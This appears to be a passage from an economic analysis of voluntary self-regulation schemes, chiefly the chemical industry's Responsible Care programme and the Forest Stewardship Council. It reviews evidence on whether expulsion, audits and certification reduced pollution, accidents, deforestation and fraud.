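Van 't Veld and Kotchen show that open membership can weaken the threat of exclusion. In their model, each member of a very large club pays more to run it or earns a smaller premium. If anyone may join, firms keep joining until membership brings almost no profit, so members have little to lose from expulsion. When consumers cannot see expulsions, such a club works only if it catches every cheat. If consumers can see expulsions, new firms stop joining earlier, because they expect that one more member would lead the others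 to cheat and that the resulting expulsions would drive customers away. An industry club may then deliberately choose imperfect monitoring, which keeps the club small and profitable without an explicit limit on membership that antitrust law might forbid.

A lax standard can also drive away a scheme's best members. In February 2025 the American soap maker Dr. Bronner's announced that it would give up its B Corp certificate, a badge that the organisation B Lab awards to companies with a social purpose. The company objected to sharing the logo with multinationals such as Nespresso, because B Lab did not require them to have all their major supply chains certified. The cost of meeting the standard can hardly have been the reason, since a company needed 80 points to qualify and Dr. Bronner's had 206.7, the highest score on record. B Lab has since revised its standards, and BusinessGreen's *First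 companies certified under revamped B Corp standards* (2026) reports that the first nine companies had met the new ones by June 2026.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group of banks that promised to align their lending with climate goals, lost members both before and after it loosened its rules. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that the six largest American banks and five leading Canadian ones left in early 2025, after which the remaining members voted to drop the mandatory targets. The Dutch bank Triodos, which had voted against the change, left because it found the new rules too lenient. Despite the looser rules, HSBC and Barclays also left later that year, and the alliance closed in October.

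Stegeman (2025), in *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*, blames the departures on the banks' unwillingness to accept commitments that cost them money. Stegeman is the chief economist of Triodos, which has its own position to defend. Members had another reason to leave. As Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) notes, some American lawmakers alleged that belonging to the alliance broke antitrust rules. Loosening the targets could not remove that legal risk, because it came from membership itself.

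### Other reasons to comply

The formula treats the firm as a single owner who cares only about profit and already knows how to comply. If managers also follow the norms of their profession, some will comply even when nobody checks, and the formula will underestimate compliance. Norms can also reduce compliance if managers see respected competitors cutting corners. Lenox doubts that informal pressure alone is enough, because in the early 1990s it did not keep heavier polluters from joining the American chemical industry's programme.

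Compliance may cost a small firm much more in its first year, when it has to write procedures and train its staff, than in later years. Expelling the firm after one bad audit could remove a member that would soon have complied willingly. A scheme with many such members may do better to offer training first and expel only those that still don't improve.

Employees who care about safety or the environment may work harder for a firm that does too. Suppose this extra effort is worth 10 a year to the firm. If employees can see whether the firm meets the standard, compliance in effect costs the firm 10 less, and at a 10% chance of exclusion the scheme can enforce a standard that costs 57 instead of 47. If they only look at the badge, the 10 is part of *b* and raises the enforceable cost by only about 5, because a cheating firm also gets the extra effort until it loses the badge.

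Fear of regulation can keep a firm in a programme even if the badge is worth nothing to it. Suppose a new law would cost each firm in an industry 300 a year. If a large company's departure would make the law 20 percentage points more likely, staying saves it an expected 60 a year. A small firm whose departure would add only 0.1 points saves 0.3, so it can leave the effort to others. Expulsion does not take this benefit away, because an expelled firm escapes the law along with everyone else. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which followed chemical firms over ten years, found evidence that they took part to keep a generally useful programme alive rather than for a benefit only members received. If so, the badge may have given these firms little that expulsion could take away, and the threat of expulsion may have been weak.

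## What did Responsible Care achieve without expelling anyone?

The trade association that runs Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, can expel members for ignoring its rules, but it is not known to have done so. Researchers have compared members with other chemical companies on pollution, accidents and share prices, and the results look much better for safety than for pollution.

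### A programme to repair a shared name

After the Bhopal gas leak of December 1984, insurers became wary even of firms whose chemical work posed no danger to the public, according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of how accidents at one chemical company affect the others. In polls that King and Lenox cite, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so a careful company could do little alone to protect its reputation.

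The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, and firms had to adopt it to stay in the association. The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes. The codes listed more than 100 practices covering emergencies, pollution, process safety, employees' health, transport and customers' handling of products.

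These codes required certain practices from firms but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

### The power to expel

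The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently operated in a way inconsistent with Responsible Care. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, it had never expelled a company on these grounds. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

At first, only an outside consultant knew how each member was doing. Nash reports that in 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to carry out every practice and started passing the names of lagging members to one of its committees. Board members and staff then contacted these firms and urged them to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure.

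The association may have become stricter later. Barnett and King mention reports that new leaders disciplined some members for lax behaviour after 2000, even though the article they cite dates from 1998. They don't say that anyone was expelled. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, still describe the association as never having expelled a member for non-compliance.

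*State Legislators Speak Out on Chemical Industry Tactics* (Painting & Coating Industry, 2012) reports that 21 state legislators asked the association in 2012 to expel three makers of flame retardants, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL. The *Chicago Tribune* had accused the companies of misrepresenting the science and of creating a group called Citizens for Fire Safety to counter opposition from firefighters. The association replied that the companies had great confidence in their products and would make their existing safety studies available. In a letter ten years later, Gann (2022), a director at the association, still listed Albemarle and ICL as members of its flame-retardant group.

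The legislators complained about lobbying, so this episode doesn't show that the association would tolerate a dangerous plant. No expulsion seems to have become public since then, although a trade association doesn't have to announce one.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American factories report their yearly releases of listed chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

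King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based the weights on the size of spill that requires emergency action, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members, as one would expect if firms joined to protect the industry's reputation. But members also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry and to pollute more than other firms in the same branch, which looks like adverse selection. However, firms already in the association had to adopt the programme to stay, so the membership in 1990 partly reflects older reasons for belonging to a trade association. King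 and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms joining or clean firms leaving after 1990.

Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was 0.045 points a year, which is small compared with the typical variation in firms' yearly changes, about 0.4 points. King and Lenox also checked whether the same firm changed its behaviour after joining or leaving, and found no significant difference. This test is weak because few firms joined or left.

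King and Lenox then compared these years with the period before the programme. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1989 than before, by about 11 percentage points a year, while members' rate of reduction rose by only about 2 points. The difference was statistically significant in all four versions of the calculation. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led campaigners and others to focus on the firms outside it. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution mainly at companies that never joined, and comparing members with those companies makes the programme look less effective than it was.

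Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. And the measure of plant size was rough. King and Lenox had employee numbers for 1996 and estimated earlier years partly from production ratios that the factories reported themselves. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might report this ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*

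Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address a more basic problem, which is that firms choose whether to belong. The programme will look less effective than it is if firms join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, and more effective than it is if firms that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity.

They solved this with *instrumental variables*. An instrumental variable is something that makes a firm more likely to join the programme but does not otherwise affect the plant under study. In their example, the chemical company Dow faces strong local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which gives it more reason to join Responsible Care. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana joins too. Pressure in New Jersey should not by itself change what the Louisiana plant emits, so if emissions there change, the programme is the more likely cause.

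An early version of their study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution attributable to the programme. In several versions of the calculation, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase that large would cancel about four years of progress.

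The estimate depends on the assumption that pressure in New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant only through Dow's membership. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, the estimate would wrongly include that improvement as an effect of the programme, and the true effect of membership would be worse than 15.9%. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the estimate would make the programme look worse than it was.

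Firms with only one plant have no sister plants to provide such a variable. To include them, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other variables, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care began. Prior membership is harder to defend, because King and Lenox found that members were already dirtier than their peers in 1990. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger do, however, control for each plant's earlier pollution.

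There is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care members did not cut their emissions faster than other firms. The evidence that the programme made pollution worse is weaker, because the estimate of that effect roughly doubled between two versions of the same study.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The results for safety are more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Using an instrumental variable, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents.

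Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The larger estimate therefore implies that members would have had a much higher accident rate without the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the same study, gives the predicted rates.

| Yearly accidents per 100 member plants | Without the programme | With the programme |
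|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents involving process safety or matters the codes cover | 6.70 | 0.95 |

The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so the two predictions for plants without the programme cannot both be right. The dataset contains only 304 accidents, too few for precise estimates. Both reductions are significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than the usual 5%, and the estimated reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant even at 10%.

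The instrumental variable was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which strict federal rules required it to cut anyway. A firm with a high share could therefore join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that these rules would not affect accidents directly, because equipment that burns off fumes does not stop a tank from exploding. But a company that rebuilds part of a plant to meet the rules may also make it safer, and that improvement would then be wrongly counted as an effect of Responsible Care.

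The smaller estimate does not rely on this assumption, though it does not account for unrecorded differences between firms. Even this smaller reduction would be substantial. Preventing 0.66 accidents per 100 plants would cut members' accident rate by more than a quarter, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

A programme that never expels anyone could plausibly reduce accidents but not pollution, because the two differ in what they cost the firm. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and much of the work of preventing them is getting managers to focus on safety. Responsible Care helped with this by making chief executives sign yearly reports and answer to one another at regional meetings. If better safety costs a firm 8 a year and saves it 10, someone only has to point this out to the firm, without threatening it. Cutting emissions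 often requires new equipment, and a firm might save nothing by releasing less of several chemicals in the inventory, because the law did not limit them.

The programme also changed how members treated other companies. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized firms, some of which had done little more than write down their existing practices. Yet all 16 had set up audits of the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short on safety.

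### Who benefited from the programme?

Barnett and King looked at whether Responsible Care protected the industry's shared reputation. They followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. An average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value before Bhopal, about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of the programme, and almost nothing afterwards.

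Barnett and King found no sign that the damage shrank steadily with time, as might be expected if the memory of Bhopal had simply faded. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the association cost other companies about 1.2 percentage points more of their value than one at a non-member. Afterwards, an accident at a member cost them slightly less than one at a non-member. A general change in the stock market or the public mood cannot easily explain this reversal, because it would have affected both kinds of accident.

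Barnett and King think better communication reassured investors. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and after an accident the association could put emergency crews in touch with experts on the chemicals involved. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears about it. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any firm communicated. Investors may have been reassured for another reason, such as expecting the programme to prevent new regulation.

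When an accident happened elsewhere, members' share prices were no better protected than those of non-members. The programme's main benefit therefore went to the whole industry, including firms that had never joined, so a member would not have lost it by being expelled.

Firms seem to have paid for Responsible Care because, as *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* found, they wanted to keep a generally useful programme alive. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which has so much to lose from the industry's bad name that paying for the programme can make sense even if smaller firms contribute nothing. The association's current chief executive, Chris Jahn, made a similar point in an interview carried by Chemycal, a service that monitors chemical regulation. He said that an incident at any chemical company "gives us a black eye", whether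 or not the company is a member.

Shared reputation can therefore hold a voluntary programme together for decades, even though it does little to make a careless member improve.

Members did get at least one benefit of their own. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that the federal workplace-safety agency made fewer planned inspections of their plants, meaning inspections not triggered by an accident or complaint. The reduction was too small to lower a plant's overall chance of inspection, so an expelled firm would probably have lost little. Lighter inspection also gives a careless firm one less reason to improve.

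### Compulsory audits

Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme, because a firm that had put all the practices in place had nothing further to aim for.

King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credits his and Lenox's critical research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

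The association announced a new system in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Every member had to hire an independent auditing firm to visit its headquarters and a sample of its plants and certify its management system. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round and must renew the certificate every three years. Outside review had previously been optional, and only about half of the members had gone through it by July 2000. The earlier review teams had also included managers from other chemical companies.

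Two studies tested whether compulsory certification made a difference. Both compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, so that a general fall in emissions or accidents would not be credited to the programme. The final version of Vidovic and colleagues' paper (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants over the same period and finds no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

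These results concern what the audits added to the existing programme, so they don't contradict Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. Responsible Care could have prevented accidents in the 1990s even if the audits prevented no additional ones.

The accident study could also have missed a moderate improvement. Its 10,315 yearly observations of plants would include only about 130 accidents if accidents were as rare as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data.

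The emissions study also has gaps, which its 2013 draft describes. Vidovic and colleagues had no membership records for 2002 to 2004, so they assumed that firms in the programme in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed throughout. They also treated every member's certification as starting in 2005, although some firms may not have finished until 2007, which would make an effect harder to detect. The draft, which used a slightly larger sample of 935 plants, found signs that members' emissions fell faster in 2009 and 2010. This could have been a delayed effect of the audits or an effect of the recession. Neither version found a reliable effect on average over the whole period.

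The draft also leaves out plants that moved into or out of the programme, so it cannot show whether the audits drove out the worst firms.

### Why the audits changed so little

The auditors certified procedures, and a plant can have a good procedure for setting targets and still set easy ones. This is probably part of the explanation, but ISO 14001 also certifies procedures and seems to have done better. Vidovic and colleagues identify two studies as the most systematic comparisons of plants with and without ISO 14001 certification, and both found that certified plants cut their emissions more.

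ISO 14001 certification may have worked better than Responsible Care because suppliers to Ford and General Motors needed it to keep their contracts. In 2000, Ford still doubted that Responsible Care's own reviews were an adequate substitute. But since the reform, Responsible Care members have been able to earn both certificates through a single combined audit, so some of them also risked losing customers.

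Audits make breaches easier to detect but do not make the association more willing to act on them. Suppose audits raise the yearly chance of detecting a cheat from 10% to 80%, but the association expels only one in a hundred of the cheats it detects. The yearly chance of expulsion then rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. For a patient firm to which the badge is worth 100 a year, the enforceable cost rises from about 1 to about 7. If expulsion would remove only a tenth of that value, because the rest comes from the industry's shared reputation, the enforceable cost stays below 1 even with audits.

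The audits may also have had little left to improve, because the law already required most of what the programme had originally asked for. The studies cannot show which of these weaknesses mattered most, because Responsible Care had all of them at once. The association also never found out whether firms would do more in order to stay. It could have found out by expelling a few, as the chemical distributors' and forest industry's associations did.

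### The programme today

Responsible Care remains compulsory for members of the American Chemistry Council, and outside auditors still check them. The council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,000 audits of members' plants since 2004. Nearly 1,200 plants are in the audit system, so if that number has stayed about the same, there have been fewer than two audits per plant in more than 20 years. Certificates last three years, but each round of audits covers only a sample of a company's plants.

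The association also publishes figures on its members' pollution, but these have become harder to interpret. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% since 2017. The 2025 edition reported a 6% fall since the same year. The table shows that other measures changed as well. "Intensity" means emissions relative to the amount produced.

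| Change since 2017 | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous air pollutants | Up 2% | Down 6% |
| Sulphur oxides | Emissions down 45% | Emissions intensity down 39% |
| Nitrogen oxides | Emissions down 19% | Emissions intensity down 15% |
| Greenhouse gases | Intensity down 14% | Intensity down 14% |

For sulphur and nitrogen oxides, the association switched from reporting total emissions to reporting intensity, so the two editions cannot be compared. Intensity can fall while total emissions rise if output grows fast enough.

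Both editions use the same label for hazardous air pollutants, but the underlying data may differ. The 2024 edition reported the 2% rise alongside a 14% increase in the number of plants reporting these pollutants. The 2025 edition omits the number of plants and does not explain why the rise became a fall. Both editions use whatever member data are currently available, so the total could have fallen because plants became cleaner, polluting companies left the association, or firms corrected earlier reports. A real improvement would have had to be fast, since going from 2% above the 2017 level to 6% below it is a fall of about 8% from one edition to the next.

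The association's publicity was favourable in both years. In November 2024, the American Chemistry Council announced "continued reductions in environmental impact" (*ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before*, 2024), although that year's figures showed hazardous air pollutants rising. A year later, it listed the 6% fall as evidence of progress (American Chemistry Council, 2025).

The safety figures look better. By June 2026, the most serious class of process accidents had fallen by 24% since 2017, and accidents during distribution by 26%. According to the article with Jahn's interview, members are three times as safe as chemical companies outside the association. This comparison does not adjust for differences in size, resources or type of plant, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had to account for before they could credit the programme with any improvement.

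The pollution figures don't compare members with non-members, so a fall among members would be little evidence of the programme's effect. During the period King and Lenox studied, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, and members reduced theirs no faster than non-members.

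## What has the Forest Stewardship Council achieved by suspending and expelling firms?

Auditors regularly suspend and end firms' Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certificates, and FSC has expelled whole corporate groups. Its record is therefore a better test of what exclusion achieves than Responsible Care's, although researchers know much less about forests that lose a certificate than about forests that gain one.

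FSC began in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a convention against tropical deforestation. Its standards now cover more than 160 million hectares, about 14% of the world's productive forest, according to *FSC General Assembly 2025* (Robinson, 2025). Robinson runs Soil Association Certification, one of the bodies that audit for FSC.

### From an audit to expulsion

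FSC issues one kind of certificate for forests and another, called a *chain-of-custody* certificate, for the companies that handle the wood afterwards. For a chair to carry the FSC logo, the sawmill, plywood factory and furniture maker that handled its wood each need a chain-of-custody certificate. A third kind lets companies mix certified wood with some types of uncertified wood.

According to Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter's *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (2015), a certification body certifies a forest by checking it against ten principles, which cover matters such as obeying the law, respecting the rights of workers and indigenous people, and protecting the most valuable habitats. The certificate lasts five years, and auditors return every year. When they find a fault, they issue a *corrective action request*, which tells the managers what they must change to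 obtain or keep the certificate.

A firm that doesn't make the change can lose its certificate temporarily or permanently. FSC uses two harsher sanctions for worse conduct. It *blocks* firms that make false claims about their wood, and it *disassociates* from companies under its Policy for Association, which covers destructive activities anywhere in a corporate group. Without that policy, a company could certify one well-run forest while a sister company cleared another. The table, based on FSC's description of its own system, shows what the firm loses at each step.

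| Step | What it costs the firm |
|---|---|
| Corrective action request | The expense of fixing the fault |
| Suspension | The logo and all sales of wood as certified, until the firm fixes the fault |
| Termination | The certificate, though the firm may apply for a new one |
| Blockage | All dealings in FSC material until the firm has met FSC's conditions, which include compensating for the volumes it falsely sold |
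| Disassociation | The certificates and trademark licences of every company in the group |

The compensation looks like a fine, but a blocked firm has to pay it only if it wants to come back.

Suspension does not always lead a firm to reform. In its questions to FSC about the Brazilian logging company Samise, Earthsight mentioned that the firm was suspended for a second time in 2025, two years after its first suspension.

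### What auditors ask forests to fix

FSC puts pressure on forest managers mostly through corrective action requests, because managers usually comply before they lose their certification. These requests show what managers will do to avoid exclusion.

*Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?* (Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage, 2017) analysed 1,162 requests that auditors issued to 35 certified forests in Mexico, or about 33 per forest. Most managers complied quickly, and the number of requests fell over time. But most requests concerned minor procedures, and they dealt more with social, economic and legal matters than with changes in the forest itself. For example, a manager might have to complete a missing document rather than stop logging beside a stream.

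So the threat of losing the certificate seems to have worked, but mostly on problems that were cheap to fix. The falling number of requests is weaker evidence of improvement, because auditors may have become less demanding as they got to know a forest, or may have listed most of the problems on their first visits.

In an earlier version of the study, Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014) suggest that the requests were minor partly because FSC certification attracts forests that are already well run. Mexico's history supports this. The organisations that introduced certification there in the 1990s deliberately started with the best-managed forests and avoided those with serious illegal logging or deforestation.

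Other researchers have read auditors' requests for changes more favourably, as Blackman and colleagues report in their review. Newsom and Hewitt examined 129 randomly chosen forests in 21 countries and found that most requests required substantial changes on the ground. Peña-Claros and colleagues studied 123 forests in ten Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that auditors raised a given problem less often at a certificate's renewal than at the first application. In Bolivia, however, Nebel and colleagues found mostly minor faults, as in Mexico. How much auditors ask for probably depends on how well a country's forests were run before they joined.

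The largest of these studies, *Twenty years of forest management certification in the tropics* (Ehrenberg-Azcárate and Peña-Claros, 2020), examines what forests had to do to become certified. It uses public audit summaries for 543 tropical forest units, covering 1995 to 2016, and analyses 4,621 corrective action requests from companies' and groups' first attempts at certification. The problems differed between regions and changed over time, so no single weakness explains why tropical forests struggle to meet the standard.

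The same study found a wave of terminated certificates across the tropics from 2008, worst in the Americas. Ehrenberg-Azcárate and Peña-Claros link it to the economic crisis, and forests that had held certificates longer coped better with outside economic pressure. This suggests many terminations had little to do with misconduct. If customers stop paying extra for certified wood, even the managers of a well-run forest may stop paying for audits. The certified area in the tropics did not grow significantly between 2008 and 2016.

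Many forest managers in Mexico have also given up their certificates. At least 100 forests had been certified since 1996, but only 48 held a certificate when Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter wrote in 2015. Managers in the northern state of Durango wanted access to European buyers, while in the south government agencies offered economic and regulatory incentives to certify. FSC could not keep a forest in the scheme once those benefits had gone.

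### Do certified forests lose fewer trees?

A certified forest may lose fewer trees than its neighbour because of the certificate, or because careful managers were more likely to apply for one. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter tried to separate these explanations with satellite images of Mexico from 2001 to 2012. Their data covered 3,010 forest units, 64 of which were certified at some point.

The researchers first matched each certified forest with up to four uncertified ones in the same region that had been about equally likely to certify, judging by features such as size, altitude and distance from a city. This left 205 forests. They then compared each forest with itself in other years, so that lasting differences between forests, such as the skill of their managers, would not distort the result. They also allowed for changes that affected every forest in a given year, such as a fall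 in timber prices. As a further check, they repeated the comparison using only forests that held a certificate at some time.

None of these comparisons showed a significant effect on deforestation. In the main results, certified forests lost slightly more trees, by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points of their area a year. That would be 18% to 33% above the usual rate, but chance could easily explain the difference. Deforestation also did not change significantly in the two years before certification, when managers might have been improving their forests to qualify.

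The study could have missed a moderate benefit. The margin of error in the matched comparison runs from a reduction in deforestation of roughly a quarter to an increase of about four-fifths. The study had only about 220 yearly observations of forests with a valid certificate. Most of the forests also had little deforestation to prevent, since the average unit lost only about 0.1% of its area a year. In southern Mexico and the Yucatán Peninsula, the rate was about three times as high and certification still had no significant effect, but that region had only 19 certified forests.

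Blackman and colleagues also checked what happened when forests lost their certificates, which bears more directly on exclusion. Deforestation did not rise significantly after a suspension or termination. If the threat of losing the certificate had been preventing much clearing, deforestation should have risen once the certificate was gone. However, suspensions were rare in the data, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise.

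Their review covers several other studies that tried to allow for differences between certified and uncertified forests.

| Place | What researchers compared | Result for certified forests |
|---|---|---|
| Kalimantan, Indonesia | Satellite images of matched forests over three periods | Less deforestation, but more small gaps inside the forest |
| Peru and Cameroon | Satellite images of matched forests, without following them over time | No reduction in deforestation |
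| Sweden | Official inspections of areas with high conservation value | No fewer breaches of the rules |
| Northern Honduras | Certified and conventional plots | Gentler practices, but fewer young trees |
| Brazilian Amazon | Several environmental measures in matched forests | Minor effects |

The Kalimantan study found the clearest benefit, and it deserves more weight than the others because only it followed forests over time. One possible reason its results differed from those in Mexico is that the forests faced different threats. A certificate can restrain a logging company that would otherwise clear land, but it has less effect on farmers or illegal loggers who never wanted one.

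The studies in the other places could not control for unrecorded differences such as managers' skill. This would normally make certification look better than it is, because good managers are more likely to apply. It therefore probably doesn't explain why the studies found no benefit in Peru, Cameroon and Sweden, unless the managers who applied there were those whose forests had hidden problems.

Deforestation is also a narrow measure of FSC's work. A satellite that detects clearings 30 metres across cannot show whether loggers wore helmets, paid indigenous communities or spared the oldest trees. The evidence shows that certification has not reliably reduced deforestation, but not how much certification has changed the way people log.

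### Resolute and the rival label

In 2014 Resolute Forest Products, a large Canadian paper and timber company, lost FSC certificates for some of its forests. Those forests kept their certification from the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, a rival industry-backed program that has also expelled members. Resolute could no longer sell wood from them as FSC-certified, but it could still truthfully call the wood certified.

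How much this cost Resolute depended on its customers. A retailer that had promised to stock only FSC paper would have had to find another supplier, but a publisher that accepted any forest label could keep buying from Resolute. Only the customers who insisted on FSC gave the company a reason to meet FSC's conditions.

A rival label therefore lowers the most that FSC can demand. Suppose FSC's badge earns a firm 100 a year, and a rival badge would earn it 70 and cost it 20. A firm that loses FSC's badge can switch and still make 50 a year. However good its audits are, FSC cannot get the firm to spend more than 50 a year on compliance, because the firm would do better to switch. If a firm that doesn't comply has a 10% chance each year of losing the badge, and values next year's money at nine-tenths of this year's, the most FSC can get it to spend falls from about 47 a year without the rival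 label to about 24 with it. A firm that already holds both labels, as Resolute did, does not have to pay for a new certificate.

Weaker labels also affect what FSC is willing to do. In 2020, critics asked why it still operated in Ukraine despite repeated scandals. According to Earthsight's *Flatpacked Forests FAQ* (2020), which prints FSC's answers with Earthsight's replies, FSC said that leaving would solve nothing because only weaker alternatives would remain. The argument is reasonable, but a firm has less reason to fear FSC's sanctions if it knows that FSC is afraid of losing it to a weaker scheme.

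### Fraud in Ukraine and in traded wood

FSC said it had terminated the certificates of 29 organisations in Ukraine, and that these cases had led it to create the status "terminated and blocked". Earthsight replied that the 29 organisations shared only 16 certificates and were all subsidiaries or suppliers of one company, the charcoal exporter Polyprom. It added that journalists and campaigners had exposed Polyprom's use of uncertified wood before FSC detected it.

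In 2019 FSC investigated the whole Ukrainian charcoal trade, suspended 11 certificates and terminated nine. FSC itself reported that further investigations had found almost no remaining errors. If its account is accurate, this is one of the clearest cases of exclusion cleaning up a supply chain, though it does not show whether the remaining traders became more honest or the dishonest ones left. A trader's exit protects FSC's customers but not the forest, because the trader can go on selling charcoal from uncertified wood without the logo.

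Some firms left without waiting for a decision. FSC counted at least 17 other Ukrainian certificate holders that had lost their certificates or left the scheme once irregularities came to light. Because that count combines the two groups, it is hard to tell how many firms the scheme punished, as with the American chemical manufacturers.

Exclusion for a breach can also depend on how auditors interpret the law. Ukraine restricts "sanitary" felling, the removal of diseased or damaged trees, during the spring breeding season. Earthsight found such logging at a certified state enterprise in Velykyi Bychkiv. FSC's auditors saw no breach because they thought the restriction applied only in areas that local authorities had designated. Earthsight pointed out that Ukraine's environmental inspectorate interpreted the law more strictly, as FSC itself had done before. FSC then asked the authorities to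 clarify the law. Until they did, the enterprise could log in the disputed areas without risking a penalty under FSC's rules.

Earthsight also notes that by 2020 only eight of the 43 certificates ever issued in Cameroon remained, six of 24 in Papua New Guinea, and none of three in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It concludes that auditors had certified operations that should never have qualified. That may be true of some, but the many terminations after 2008 suggest that others left because certification was no longer profitable.

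Fraud among traders is harder to detect than bad logging, because the evidence is spread across many companies' accounts. Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025) explains that companies can buy and sell wood as FSC-certified without reporting the volumes to FSC. A trader can therefore buy a small amount of certified wood and sell a much larger amount with the logo. Auditors review each trader's invoices once a year, but nobody routinely compares them with its suppliers' and customers' invoices.

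FSC does make such comparisons for selected products, a process it calls transaction verification. Peter Feilberg, who heads the non-profit Preferred by Nature, told Mongabay that this covers a tiny share of the trade. A verification can take one to two years, by which time the falsely labelled goods have long been sold. Laboratory tests can sometimes show where wood grew, but cannot distinguish certified from uncertified trees of the same species in the same country.

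Estimates of the fraud vary widely and are hard to check. Phil Guillery, FSC's integrity director from 2011 to 2021, believed that 20% to 30% of claims were false in his time and saw no sign that the share had fallen since. FSC called his estimate unsubstantiated and out of date, but an unnamed FSC official told Mongabay that the true share was probably higher. Guillery and the official were well placed to know, but neither described a random sample of claims, which a reliable estimate would need. Earthsight put the value of the fraud at $10 billion to $30 billion a year, a figure that Mongabay could not verify.

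Earthsight counted ten cases since 2017 that FSC had confirmed as fraud on its website, and outsiders had apparently prompted all but one. FSC says its oversight is proactive and that journalists and campaigners are only some of its sources, but it gave Mongabay no examples. If Earthsight's count is right, a fraudulent trader is less likely to be caught by its yearly audit than by outsiders such as journalists.

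Outsiders also watch the forests. Suomen luonnonsuojeluliitto, a Finnish conservation group that monitors FSC-certified companies, announced in a press release on 3 December 2026 (*Metsäyhtiöt kiinni FSC-rikkeistä*) that all the large forest companies had been caught breaking the certificate's rules. Such a finding tests FSC's willingness to act as well as its ability to detect breaches, because it can hardly exclude all of a country's large forest companies without losing much of its business there.

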